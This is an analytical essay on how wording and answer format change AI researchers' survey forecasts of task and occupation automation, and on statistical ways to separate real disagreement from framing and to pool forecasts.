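The almost constant ratio is not strong evidence for the theory. The median answers give a ratio of 21 for 20 years and 9 for the longest period, so the regularity may come from averaging people with very different views. A group that had good reasons to believe jobs are harder than tasks could also produce a constant ratio. The effect is also larger than in the experiment on causes of death, where the increase from 58% to 73% roughly doubles the odds.

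The survey contains another small test of the same idea. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a comparable loss of human power. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control future AI systems will cause the same outcome, which is only one way AI advances could cause it. The narrower event cannot be more likely, yet 51% of the people asked about it gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about the broader one. Support theory predicts this, because the narrower question names a mechanism. But the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

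The organisers could test whether support theory explains the gap by varying the list of examples shown before the occupation question. Some respondents would see no examples, and others would see four occupations that are easy to automate, such as cashier or telephone operator. If people treat the examples as typical of all occupations, the easy list should make full automation seem sooner. Support theory predicts no such shift, because each listed occupation, even an easy one, is another way full automation could fail.

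### Partition dependence

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related bias in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They gave different groups of people the same range of possibilities, divided into different categories, and asked them to assign a probability to each category. The answers leaned towards equal probabilities for each category, so a possibility received more probability in total when it was split into more categories. Fox and Clemen call this *partition dependence*. They attribute it to people starting with equal probabilities and then adjusting too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but it also appeared among experts in decision analysis.

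The fixed-years format divides the future into four periods, for example the next 10 years, years 11 to 20, years 21 to 50, and everything later. Someone who began with equal shares would give each period 25%, giving cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. Both wordings create the same number of periods, so partition dependence should move both sets of answers towards the same figures and narrow the gap. The only difference is that the task question uses 40 years instead of 50, which would make the task milestone seem slightly closer. This effect is in the right direction but far too small to explain the gap, and it could not apply to the fixed-probabilities format, where the gap is just as clear.

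The answers show little sign of equal shares. The median answers for tasks are well below 25%, 50% and 75%, and the medians for occupations are far from those values.

A different division could instead push the dates back, as support theory also predicts. If the preceding questions lead people to see five ways for full automation to fail (four occupations and one of their own choosing) and one way for it to succeed, giving each outcome an equal share would leave full automation only one chance in six. But nobody asked the respondents to divide 100% among these outcomes, so Fox and Clemen's experiments offer less support for this version of the explanation.

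### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The same survey contains a second effect of wording, and here both groups were clearly asked about the same milestone. In 2023, people given the task wording put an even chance of the milestone 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format (875 answers) and 34 years away in the fixed-years format (837 answers). Grace and colleagues also found later dates in the fixed-years format in 2016 and 2022.

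The raw medians show the same doubling. In the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 50% chance within 40 years. Half of the group therefore gave 50% or less for that period and would need at least 40 years to reach 50%, so the implied median date is 40 years away. When asked for the date directly, people gave a median of 20 years. For a 10% chance, the figures are 10 years and 5. The occupation milestone reaches 10% after 50 years in the fixed-years format and 40 years in the fixed-probabilities format, which is a larger gap in years than the previous 10% figures show, but a smaller one in proportion.

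The answer format cannot explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because about half of the respondents to each wording got each format. For comparison, changing the format doubles the forecast time to a 50% chance of the task milestone, while asking about occupations instead of tasks makes it almost four times as long.

Partition dependence does not account for the format effect either. A curve through the median fixed-probabilities answers gives the task milestone about a 25% chance within 10 years, 51% within 20 and 82% within 40. This splits the probability roughly equally among the four periods those dates create, so a pull towards equal shares would hardly change the figures. But the median fixed-years answers are much lower.

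A more promising explanation is that the fixed-probabilities format implies the milestone will arrive. Respondents must say how many years it will take to reach, for example, a 90% chance, and a sceptic has to write "never" to object. In the fixed-years format, the same person can enter low probabilities. The organisers could test this explanation by first asking everyone whether the milestone will ever be reached. If it is right, the two formats should give closer results among people who say yes.

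Patrick Levermore, who in 2023 scored the survey's 2016 forecasts against later events, questioned whether the effect always runs in the same direction. It may not for milestones expected within a few years, which include most of the 39 single tasks. The earliest date in the fixed-years format is ten years ahead, so someone who expects a milestone in three years can only say that it will very probably happen within ten. The timing within those ten years then has to be estimated from the fitted curve, and the estimate may be too early or too late. The evidence for a consistent delay is much better for distant milestones such as "every task".

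### A much larger effect on estimates of existential risk

Wording can matter far more than it does in these forecasts. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates with no special expertise how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Some gave a percentage, and their median answer was 2%. Others first saw the odds of several very unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 30 million.

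The first answer is 600,000 times the second, a gap Grace and colleagues describe as "nearly six orders of magnitude". In the institute's forecasting tournament the year before, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on shorter-range questions. These medians differ by a factor of about eight, which is much smaller than the effect of wording on the graduates.

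Part of the reason is probably that very small numbers are awkward to express as percentages. A person who thinks an event extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% because it looks small, without considering that 1% is one chance in a hundred. Examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning show that probabilities can be far lower. But the experiment changed the examples and the form of the answer together, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The comparison between tasks and occupations has the same weakness.

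Grace and colleagues think a similar effect could apply to their own respondents, although training in mathematics may protect researchers to some extent. As evidence against the effect, they note that the researchers who had thought most about the risks of AI gave higher estimates than the rest. If familiarity with small probabilities lowered people's estimates, this group should have given the lowest ones. But the groups were not randomly assigned, and people who are already worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

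## Telling an effect of wording from real disagreement

Adamczewski combines the answers to the two wordings and suggests a plain-language summary that includes the sentence "There was substantial disagreement among experts". His evidence is that the middle half of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. But he weighted the two wordings equally, so part of that range would exist even if all the experts had the same expectations about AI. He concedes in a footnote that some people would rather call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

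Two people *really disagree* when they give different probabilities for the same event under the same conditions. The conditions include the date they answer and anything the question tells them to assume, such as the absence of a disaster. The two people don't have to know the same things. If one researcher expects automation earlier than her colleague does because she has used a system he has never seen, they really disagree, even if he would change his mind after trying it.

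Two people can give different numbers without disagreeing. Someone who gives the "every task" milestone a 50% chance by 2047 and someone who gives the "all occupations" milestone a 10% chance by then may have the same expectations about machines. They disagree only if both accept that the task milestone implies the occupation milestone. Two people who both answer 50% may still disagree, since they may have different events in mind.

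### What goes into an answer

A simple statistical model separates the ingredients of an answer:

answer = shared level + person + wording + person-by-wording interaction + noise

or, for person *i* and wording *w*,

y_iw = μ + a_i + b_w + c_iw + e_iw.

Each answer is the number of years until the milestone has an even chance of having been reached. Taking the logarithms of these answers makes sense because the step from 10 to 20 years then counts as much as the step from 50 to 100. Adding a term to the logarithm multiplies the number of years.

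Suppose a researcher gets the occupation wording. The shared level μ is about 37 years, the geometric mean of the two median answers, 20 and 70. The wording term multiplies it by 1.9, which gives 70. If she is more optimistic about AI than most of her colleagues, her person term might halve this to 35. If she also thinks of surgeons more than other people do when she reads "occupation", this interaction might multiply the figure by 1.5, to about 52. She then writes 50 because it is a round number. The rounding belongs to the noise, as does anything else that would change if she answered the same question again next week.

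The person term is the closest thing in the model to real disagreement, but it can also include differences in how people interpret the questions. For example, both wordings contain the phrase "better and more cheaply". Someone who interprets it very strictly will give late dates under either wording, and this effect will be included in the person term.

Because each respondent saw only one wording, chosen at random, the difference between the two groups estimates the wording term. Within a group, we can measure only the combined spread of the person, interaction and noise terms. So researchers with firm but conflicting views could give the same answers as researchers who share one view and guess randomly around it.

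Asking everyone both wordings would give a more precise estimate of the wording effect, because subtracting one of a person's answers from the other cancels out that person's own level. The two answers would also be correlated to the extent that some people give later dates whatever the wording. If the interaction and noise in one answer are unrelated to those in the other, the covariance of the two answers equals the variance of the person term. Separating interaction from noise would require more, such as asking some people the same wording twice, several weeks apart.

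When one person answers both questions, the first answer can influence the second. A researcher who has just written 20 years for tasks might write 20 for occupations because she notices the logical connection, because she wants to look consistent, or because the number is still in her head. The gap between her answers shrinks in each case, and we can't tell from the data why.

The organisers could limit the damage by asking half of the respondents about tasks first and the other half about occupations first. The first answers would then repeat the existing experiment, and the second answers would show how much people's answers shift once they have seen both questions. If the order mattered a lot, only the first answers would be safe to use for the original comparison, and the second question would have taken up scarce questionnaire time. Leaving a few weeks between the questions would weaken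 the first question's influence on the second answer, but some respondents would not come back.

### How much of the spread comes from the wording

The published 2023 answers are enough to roughly separate the effect of wording from everything else. For a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities format, Adamczewski gives a median of 20 years for tasks, with 7 years at the 15th percentile and 50 at the 85th. For occupations, the median is 70 years, with 20 at the 15th percentile and 200 at the 85th.

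On a log scale these answers are roughly symmetric. The task median is 2.9 times the lower percentile, and the upper percentile is 2.5 times the median. For occupations the factors are 3.5 and 2.9. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve, is therefore a tolerable approximation. The 15th and 85th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.07 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviations of the log answers are

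tasks: ln(50/7) / 2.07 ≈ 0.95

occupations: ln(200/20) / 2.07 ≈ 1.11.

Squaring these gives variances of 0.90 and 1.23. With equal weight on the two wordings, the average variance within a group is 1.07. The variance between the groups is the square of half the distance between their medians:

(½ × ln(70/20))² ≈ 0.39.

Wording accounts for 0.39 of the total of 1.46, or about 27%. Sampling error in the medians alone could put that share anywhere from about 22% to 32%. There were more than twice as many answers about tasks, but weighting the groups by their actual sizes lowers the estimate only to 25%.

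With a share of 27%, the groups still overlap a lot. If one person is drawn at random from each, the person asked about tasks gives the later date about one time in five. Pooling the groups still makes the experts look more divided than they are within either group. The 85th percentile is about 7 times the 15th for tasks and 10 times for occupations, but about 12 times in an equal mixture of the two (roughly 134 years compared with 11).

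Forecasts also vary more in the group asked about occupations. Random assignment gives both groups the same spread of personal tendencies, apart from sampling error, so the extra variance probably comes from interaction or noise. Researchers may differ more in how they react to "all occupations", or their guesses about it may be more random.

The result depends strongly on which of the three probabilities is used. The same calculation for the other two gives these 15th percentiles, medians and 85th percentiles for each group, in years.

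| Chance of the milestone | Tasks | Occupations | Share of variance from wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2, 5, 20 | 10, 40, 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 7, 20, 50 | 20, 70, 200 | 27% |
| 90% | 15, 50, 100 | 35, 100, 500 | 9% |

The wording matters most for the earliest date people consider possible for the milestone. The median occupation answer is eight times the task answer for a 10% chance but only twice as large for a 90% chance. A planner worried about early automation therefore has particular reason to doubt that experts who answered different questions really disagree.

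All of these shares describe the bulk of the answers and leave out the extremes. Three answers of "never", each recorded as 100 million years, would more than double the log variance of the occupation group but barely change the percentiles. Yet people who expect the milestone never to arrive may be the ones who disagree most with everyone else.

### Different readings of the same wording

The 27% includes only differences between the two groups. People in the same group may also have understood their question differently, and the resulting spread falls within the other 73%. If the wording effect is due to differences in meaning, 27% is therefore a lower bound on the share due to meaning.

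Suppose half of the people given the task wording count whole jobs as tasks, and the other half count only bounded pieces of work. If the two readings lead to dates that differ by a factor of 3.5, as the group medians do, they account for 0.39 of the 0.90 variance within the task group. Since that group has half the weight, this adds about 0.20 to the 0.39 variance between the groups, and the share of total variance due to meaning rises from 27% to 40%. Different readings of the occupation wording would raise it further.

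Grace and colleagues, who tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, consider such differences in reading possible.

The lower bound needs a qualification because the preceding questions and the clause about disruption also differed between the groups. If thinking about surgeons makes people more cautious without changing what they take "all occupations" to mean, part of the 27% comes from the questionnaire rather than from a difference in meaning, though neither is real disagreement.

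Few respondents report deep disagreement with other researchers. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". These answers are compatible with the wide spread of dates. In the lognormal approximation, the 44% of people closest to the median give between about 12 and 35 years, a range many of them might consider small for such a distant event. But respondents could be wrong about what the typical researcher thinks, so their answers are poor evidence of how much they really disagree.

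### Removing the contested words

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether people disagree about the world or only about words. They stop using the suspect term and look for a part of the original dispute on which they still disagree. If they find one, the dispute was not merely verbal; otherwise, it probably was.

Suppose one researcher expects machines to do "every task" in 20 years and another expects them to do "all occupations" in 70. To apply the test, they would avoid both phrases, as well as "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor", and forecast particular achievements. For example, they could forecast whether machines will be able by 2050 to wire a new house, run a hospital department, or teach a primary-school class for a year with better results and at lower cost than a human teacher. If they give similar probabilities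 across a long and varied list, the 50-year difference came from the wording, but if one of them is consistently more doubtful about the same achievements, they really disagree.

The survey already contains questions of this kind, because it asks about individual jobs. Adamczewski examines the fixed-years answers about retail salespeople. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 30% to 90% that machines would be able to do the job within 20 years, and the middle 70% gave chances from 10% to 98%. For "every task" over the same period, the middle 70% gave chances from 4% to 75%, so replacing a vague phrase with a familiar job did not narrow the range.

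This suggests that much of the spread within each wording comes from something other than confusion about "task" or "occupation". The comparison is imperfect because the typical answer for salespeople is closer to 50%, which leaves more room for answers to vary in both directions. The job is also somewhat open to interpretation, since selling groceries is different from selling wedding dresses. Chalmers's test cannot remove noise either, because careless answers would vary just as widely if the question were perfectly clear.

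### Comparing forecasts from different sources

The same difficulty arises when people compare the survey with other forecasts, such as those from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

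The superforecasters' date is the same as the survey's average for "every task", but the two questions have little else in common.

| | Survey, tasks | Survey, occupations | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Must outperform | Human workers | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
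| Cost | Lower than a person's | Lower than a person's | Up to five times a person's |
| Availability | Machines can do it | Machines could be built | A commercial product |
| Condition | No major disruption to science | None | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Time of answers | October 2023 | October 2023 | April and May 2026 |
| Summary | Average of probabilities | Average of probabilities | Median of dates |
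| Result | 2047 | 2116 | 2050 (experts) |

LEAP's milestone is easier in that it leaves out physical work, lets the system fail a tenth of the tasks and allows a higher cost, but harder in that the system must beat an unusually good professional and be on sale. LEAP's definition also combines occupations with tasks, so neither of the survey's wordings matches it exactly. In a footnote, the institute describes the milestone differently again, as beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

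The condition has a particularly large effect. Panelists first gave the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened at all. The median probability was 80%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. If one treats the medians as a single person's beliefs, multiplying by 80% gives an unconditional chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An unconditional forecast would therefore reach 50% between those years, perhaps around 2057.

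Applying the same condition to the survey moves its dates earlier. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the occupation forecast reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. A straight line between those points puts it at about 45% in 2100. The line reaches half of that, 22.5%, around 2055, which is therefore the median date if full automation arrives before 2100. The same calculation for tasks gives about 2041. With the same answers, the gap between tasks and occupations shrinks from more than 60 years to about 14. Most of the 66-year difference between LEAP's 2050 and the survey's 2116 therefore comes from the condition rather than from disagreement between the two groups of experts.

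The panel also answered a question that avoids the term "AGI". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. The institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. A published measurement will determine the answer, so these gaps are much less likely to come from differences in meaning. The public may still have understood the benchmark less well than the experts did.

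Predictions of much earlier AGI need the same care. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts the survey's 2047 with prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates fall in the 2030s. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has two well-known AGI questions, and both define the milestone by a set of tests. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, includes a Turing test, school mathematics and an old video game. The harder one includes a longer Turing test, exam and programming questions, and the assembly of a model car.

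Neither Metaculus question requires machines to do every job or to cost less than people, so someone can coherently expect a system to pass all of these tests decades before machines can replace every worker. The harder Metaculus question is not clearly harder or easier than LEAP's, because it includes a physical task while LEAP's covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and some may take part in other forecasting projects, so comparing the sources does not cleanly compare separate groups of people.

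### When a share of the panel looks like a probability

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, led to a dispute about what the answers measured. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality. It reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Critics objected that panelists had forecast a share of votes, not a probability.

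The two quantities can be very different. One forecaster might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both can answer 23%, but only the second thinks unmistakably rapid progress is possible. The second forecaster could also answer 0%, since that is the most likely share of the vote.

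If everyone reports the average share they expect, the answer is

expected share = Σ P(future) × share of the panel choosing the scenario in that future.

The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario equals the scenario's probability only if the panel would be unanimous in every possible future. One of the survey's researchers defended the approach as a way to let the panel's collective judgement settle a question that has no objective measure. That is a reasonable way to decide which scenario came true, but a forecast of votes is still not the probability of the scenario. The institute later changed its description to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question on AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

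### The same words about different jobs

People may be forecasting different events even when the questions are worded identically. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of US workers thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of their own present work by 2030, compared with more than half of the staff. On average, staff put the share at 75% and US workers at 28%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* (2026).

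"My current work" means the same thing to everyone but refers to a different job for each person, so the two groups could give these answers without disagreeing. Suppose they all expect AI to be able to do 80% of desk work and 10% of manual work by 2030. Workers who spend a quarter of their time on desk work would give an average of about 28%, and employees of a company where desk work takes up 93% of the time would give an average of about 75%.

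But if jobs explained the whole difference, Americans with technical jobs should answer much as Anthropic's staff do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* (2026) reports that US workers in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do 33% of their work, while those among them who use AI regularly expect 40%. Comparing the staff with these regular users reduces the gap from 47 percentage points to 35, so about three quarters of it remains. The groups match only roughly, because the American group includes many kinds of engineers and scientists, and Anthropic's survey covered all of its departments, not only the technical ones. A better test would ask both groups about the same list of jobs, such as nurse, lorry driver and software engineer at a bank.

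Other questions in the survey do refer to the same thing for everyone. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The groups might have different ideas of what counts as "Nobel-level", but their views of present-day AI suggest that they understand at least some demanding tasks similarly. About a quarter of each group thinks AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid. For 2027, the figures are about 90% of staff and 38% of US adults. If the staff had a lower standard for what counts as a study, more of them should also have said that today's AI can do this.

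The answer options differed slightly. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that only the public could choose "don't know". The researchers left out these answers, which made up 12% to 21% depending on the question. This difference cannot explain the gap on Nobel-level discoveries. Even if 21% of the public chose "don't know" and all of them would otherwise have said yes, the public's figure would rise only from 39% to 52%.

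The two groups also disagree about the US unemployment rate in 2030, which is the same quantity for both. Most of the staff expect it to exceed 12%, while most US workers expect about 8% or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this relationship is about equally strong in both groups. People may be judging the whole economy by their own job, in which case a programmer and a roofer who start from different jobs end up in real disagreement about the same economy. But general confidence in AI could also raise a person's answers to both questions, and we can't distinguish these explanations with a survey that asks each person only about their own job.

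## Pooling the answers as if they were to one question

Some readers need a single date, however much of the gap between forecasts comes from the wording. *Pooling* means combining several forecasts into one by a stated rule, and the simplest way is to treat all the answers as answers to the same question. Two arguments support this. The bias argument is that both wordings measure the same belief, each with its own error, so an average should be more accurate than either answer alone. The ambiguity argument is that the wordings may describe different milestones, but pooling makes sense when it is unclear which one somebody means by a phrase such as "human-level AI".

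### Averaging out a bias

Suppose researchers have a single belief about when machines will be able to do all human work, the one they would report after thinking about it for a week. Each wording then shifts their quick answers by some amount:

task answer = belief + b_T

occupation answer = belief + b_O

The average of the two answers is the belief plus (b_T + b_O)/2, so it equals the belief only if the two biases are equal and opposite. The survey cannot show whether they are, because subtracting one answer from the other leaves only b_O − b_T, and infinitely many pairs of biases have the same difference.

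Bathroom scales have the same problem. If one shows 70 kg and another shows 76 kg, the average of 73 kg is right only if the first reads 3 kg too low and the second 3 kg too high. But the first scale may be accurate, or both may read too high, and stepping on each a thousand times would not tell you which is true.

The geometric mean of the two median answers, 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, is about 37 years. If the considered belief is 37 years, averaging removes the whole error. If it is 20 or 70, one of the wordings was already right and the average is off by a factor of 1.9. If it is 100, the average is off by a factor of 2.7, and the occupation answers alone are much closer. The average beats both wordings only when the considered belief is between about 27 and 51 years. Averaging guarantees only that the result is no further from the considered belief than the worse of the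 two wordings.

A larger sample would not remove the bias that comes from a question's wording. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other contexts. That works when people's errors differ and offset one another. But everyone who saw the task wording was exposed to the same bias, so it remains even in the average of 1,714 answers. Grace and colleagues treat the large framing effects as evidence that even the survey's aggregate answers may be inaccurate.

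The task and occupation answers may well be biased in opposite directions, if people forget the hardest tasks but dwell too much on the hardest occupations. Averaging would then remove part of the error. But if the example occupations only make people more careful, the occupation answers are more accurate, and averaging them with the task answers makes the forecast worse. To find out, researchers could give a small group both definitions, a long list of jobs and a day to discuss them, then compare the group's dates with the quick answers.

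The survey's organisers already rely on the bias argument when they merge the two answer formats. The task milestone reaches a 50% chance after 17 years in one format and 34 in the other. The published forecast weights the formats equally and reaches 50% after 24 years. Grace and colleagues acknowledge they do not know which format is more accurate.

### When it is unclear which milestone is meant

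The ambiguity argument does not need the biases to cancel. Suppose a charity has promised to change its strategy "when AI reaches human level", and nobody recorded what the founders meant. Let *w* be the probability that they meant the task milestone, and 1 − *w* the probability that they meant the occupation milestone. The chance that AI reaches "human level" by a given year is then

w × P(tasks) + (1 − w) × P(occupations).

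This is a *linear pool*, a weighted arithmetic average of probabilities for the same event. Here it follows from the rules of probability, as long as what the founders meant has no bearing on how fast AI progresses. The weight *w* concerns the meaning of a phrase, not how well either group of researchers forecasts.

The survey's own curves are also linear pools, but they combine different people's answers rather than different meanings. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the overall forecast as an "equal mixture" of the curves fitted to individual answers. Pooling across wordings combines two of these mixtures.

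With *w* at one half, the charity can read its forecast from the published curves. Around 2050, the task curve is at about 50% and the occupation curve at about 20%:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%.

In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the task curve reaches 80% in 2110, the same year in which the occupation curve reaches 50%. The published date for the latter is 2116, so 2113 is a reasonable compromise:

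0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%.

A straight line between these two points crosses 50% around 2080. The true crossing is probably a few years earlier, because both curves rise more slowly over time.

The results depend on the weights. The dates in the last column are approximate, and all but those in the top and bottom rows also assume a straight line.

| Weight on tasks | Chance around 2050 | Chance around 2113 | Year of an even chance |
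|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% | 2113 |
| 25% | 28% | 58% | 2095 |
| 50% | 35% | 65% | 2080 |
| 75% | 43% | 73% | 2065 |
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 2047 |

Each ten-point change in the weight changes the probability by three points and the date by about six years. If six of the charity's ten trustees think the founders meant tasks and four think they meant occupations, a 60% weight on tasks is a sensible starting point. It gives a 38% chance around 2050 and a 50% chance in the mid-2070s.

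The survey answers can't determine the weight, because 2,488 forecasts of when machines will reach a milestone contain no information about what the charity's founders meant. One half is a natural choice for somebody who has no idea what they meant, but it is still an assumption. People who write their own definition don't need the pool, because they can decide which milestone they care about and set *w* to 0 or 1.

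The clause about disruption applies only to the task forecast. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that rules out the task milestone by 2050, the task figure falls from 50% to 45% and the equally weighted pool falls from 35% to 32.5%. This correction is small compared with the effect of changing the weight.

### Adamczewski's pooled forecast

Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis was the first to combine the survey's two wordings into one forecast. He treats them as two framings of one question. The argument that their biases cancel starts from the same premise, but he never claims that they do. His case for pooling is mainly about communication.

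He first fits a curve to each person's three answers. He needs the curves to combine the two answer formats, and to combine the wordings over the full range of dates, because the fixed-years format asks about 40 years for tasks but 50 for occupations. When one of the organisers' gamma curves fits badly, it tends to pass through two of the answers and miss the one at 10% or 90%.

Adamczewski traces this partly to the organisers' use of squared errors, which count a miss from 90% to 99% the same as a miss from 50% to 59%. But moving from 90% to 99% changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, which is a far bigger change of opinion. He prefers the *log loss*, which for a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q* is

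−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

This penalty grows without limit as *q* approaches certainty while *p* does not. He doesn't need the penalty for his final forecast, because he uses more flexible curves that pass through all three answers. The formulas behind these curves are proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves and the rest of his code, so others can check the later steps.

He then gives the two wordings equal weight by drawing repeatedly from the answers about occupations, which are fewer, until they count as much as the answers about tasks. With the published sample sizes, each occupation answer counts about 2.2 times on average. Without this step, the answers about tasks would have had 69% of the weight.

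Finally, he takes the median of the curves' probabilities for each year. Taking the median of the dates at which the curves reach a given probability would have given the same result. He suspects that this is always true but has no proof, though there is a short one. The median probability for 2073 is at least 50% exactly when at least half of the curves have reached 50% by then. That is the same as at least half of the 50% dates falling in or before 2073, which means that the median date is 2073 or earlier. The argument works for any other year and probability.

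The pooled forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The table compares it with the separate forecasts and with the equal linear pool. The dates for the equal linear pool are rough readings between the published points.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Equal linear pool (mean) | about 2036 | about 2080 | between 2110 and 2843 |
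| Adamczewski's pool (median) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski adds a large group of much later forecasts to the task forecasts, yet the 80% date moves earlier, from 2110 to 2103. The change from the mean to the median caused this. Pooling alone could not have moved the date earlier, because any average of the two mean curves reaches 80% no earlier than the task curve does.

At the early end, the median has the opposite effect. The equal linear pool gives about 34% for 2048, whereas the median gives 20%. Using the median instead of the mean therefore changes the probability of automation in the next few decades about as much as lowering the weight on tasks from one half to zero.

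Adamczewski reports moderate confidence that pooling the wordings is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median is, though both choices affect the result a lot. He has high confidence in the flexible curves, which hardly change the result.

### Why the pooled date is not the midpoint

The midpoint between 2047 and 2116 is the end of 2081, more than eight years later than 2073. Neither method averages the two dates, and the linear pool comes close to their midpoint only because both curves happen to rise by about 30 points between 2050 and 2110.

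A small example shows what the median does. Suppose three people asked about tasks answer 10, 20 and 40 years, and three asked about occupations answer 40, 80 and 160. The medians of the groups are 20 and 80 years, and the midpoint of those is 50. But the six answers in order are

10, 20, 40, 40, 80, 160,

and their median is 40. In both groups each answer is twice the one before, so the later answers are further apart in years. The pooled median falls at the point that is twice the lower group median and half the upper one, √(20 × 80) = 40.

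The survey answers follow roughly the same pattern, since they are spread fairly evenly on a log scale. The published even-chance dates of 2047 and 2116 were 24 and 93 years away in 2023. Their geometric mean is √(24 × 93), or about 47 years, which gives 2070. Adamczewski's 2073 is only three years later. This estimate is approximate because the published dates come from means of probabilities, but he finds that his method gives very similar even-chance dates when he applies it to each wording separately.

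By the same calculation, the bias argument supports 2073 only if the task wording makes researchers' dates about half as distant as they should be and the occupation wording makes them nearly twice as distant.

### When opinion has two clusters

When the answers form two clusters, the median falls in whichever cluster is larger.

Suppose 55 out of 100 researchers give a 5% chance of full automation by 2080 and the other 45 give 95%. The mean is 45.5% and the median is 5%. If only six researchers switch from 5% to 95%, the mean rises to 50.9% but the median jumps to 95%.

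Something similar happens along a forecast curve as the date moves further into the future and more researchers think the milestone will have arrived. The median stays low while those researchers are a minority and rises quickly once they are a majority. Adamczewski compared the mean and the median for tasks, for all occupations and for the four single jobs in the survey. In all six cases the median started below the mean and ended above it. For all occupations, it had passed the mean by the year 2200. A median curve is therefore steeper than a mean curve, which makes the date look less uncertain.

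Pooling answers to differently worded questions can produce clusters even when people agree. Suppose every researcher would give a 60% chance of reaching the tasks milestone by 2050 and a 10% chance of reaching the occupations milestone by then, but half are asked only about tasks and half only about occupations. If a reader thinks the two milestones are equally likely to be the one that matters, each researcher's forecasts imply a 35% chance, which is also the mean of the answers. But the median would be 60% with one extra answer about tasks and 10% with one extra answer about occupations.

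Real answers from the two groups overlap, so the pooled median doesn't jump like this. The example still shows a reason to prefer the mean when pooling is meant to allow for an ambiguous milestone. Because the wordings were assigned at random, the mean of the answers, unlike the median, estimates the average forecast the researchers would give for the mixture, even though each researcher answered only one wording.

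The median is easier to justify within a single wording, because it limits the influence of people who misread the question or typed a random number, as long as they are few. The mean gives their answers full weight, but it does the same for a thoughtful minority that might be right. One can combine the methods by taking the median within each wording and then averaging the two medians. With the raw fixed-years answers for 2043, this gives 16% (the average of 30% and 2%), whereas using means throughout gives 23.5%.

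### The geometric mean of odds

The arithmetic mean hardly distinguishes a very small probability from a tiny one. If one forecaster gives 10% and another 1%, their mean is 5.5%. If the second gives 0.1% instead, the mean is still 5.05%, although that forecaster now thinks the event is about ten times less likely. A popular alternative, the *geometric mean of odds*, takes more notice of the difference. It converts each probability into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies them, and takes the *n*th root for *n* forecasters:

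pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

In Adamczewski's example, combining 10% and 1% now gives about 3.2%, while combining 10% and 0.1% gives about 1.0%. This sensitivity to extreme probabilities is attractive if the people who state them have good reasons, but if they are merely overconfident, the method gives them too much influence.

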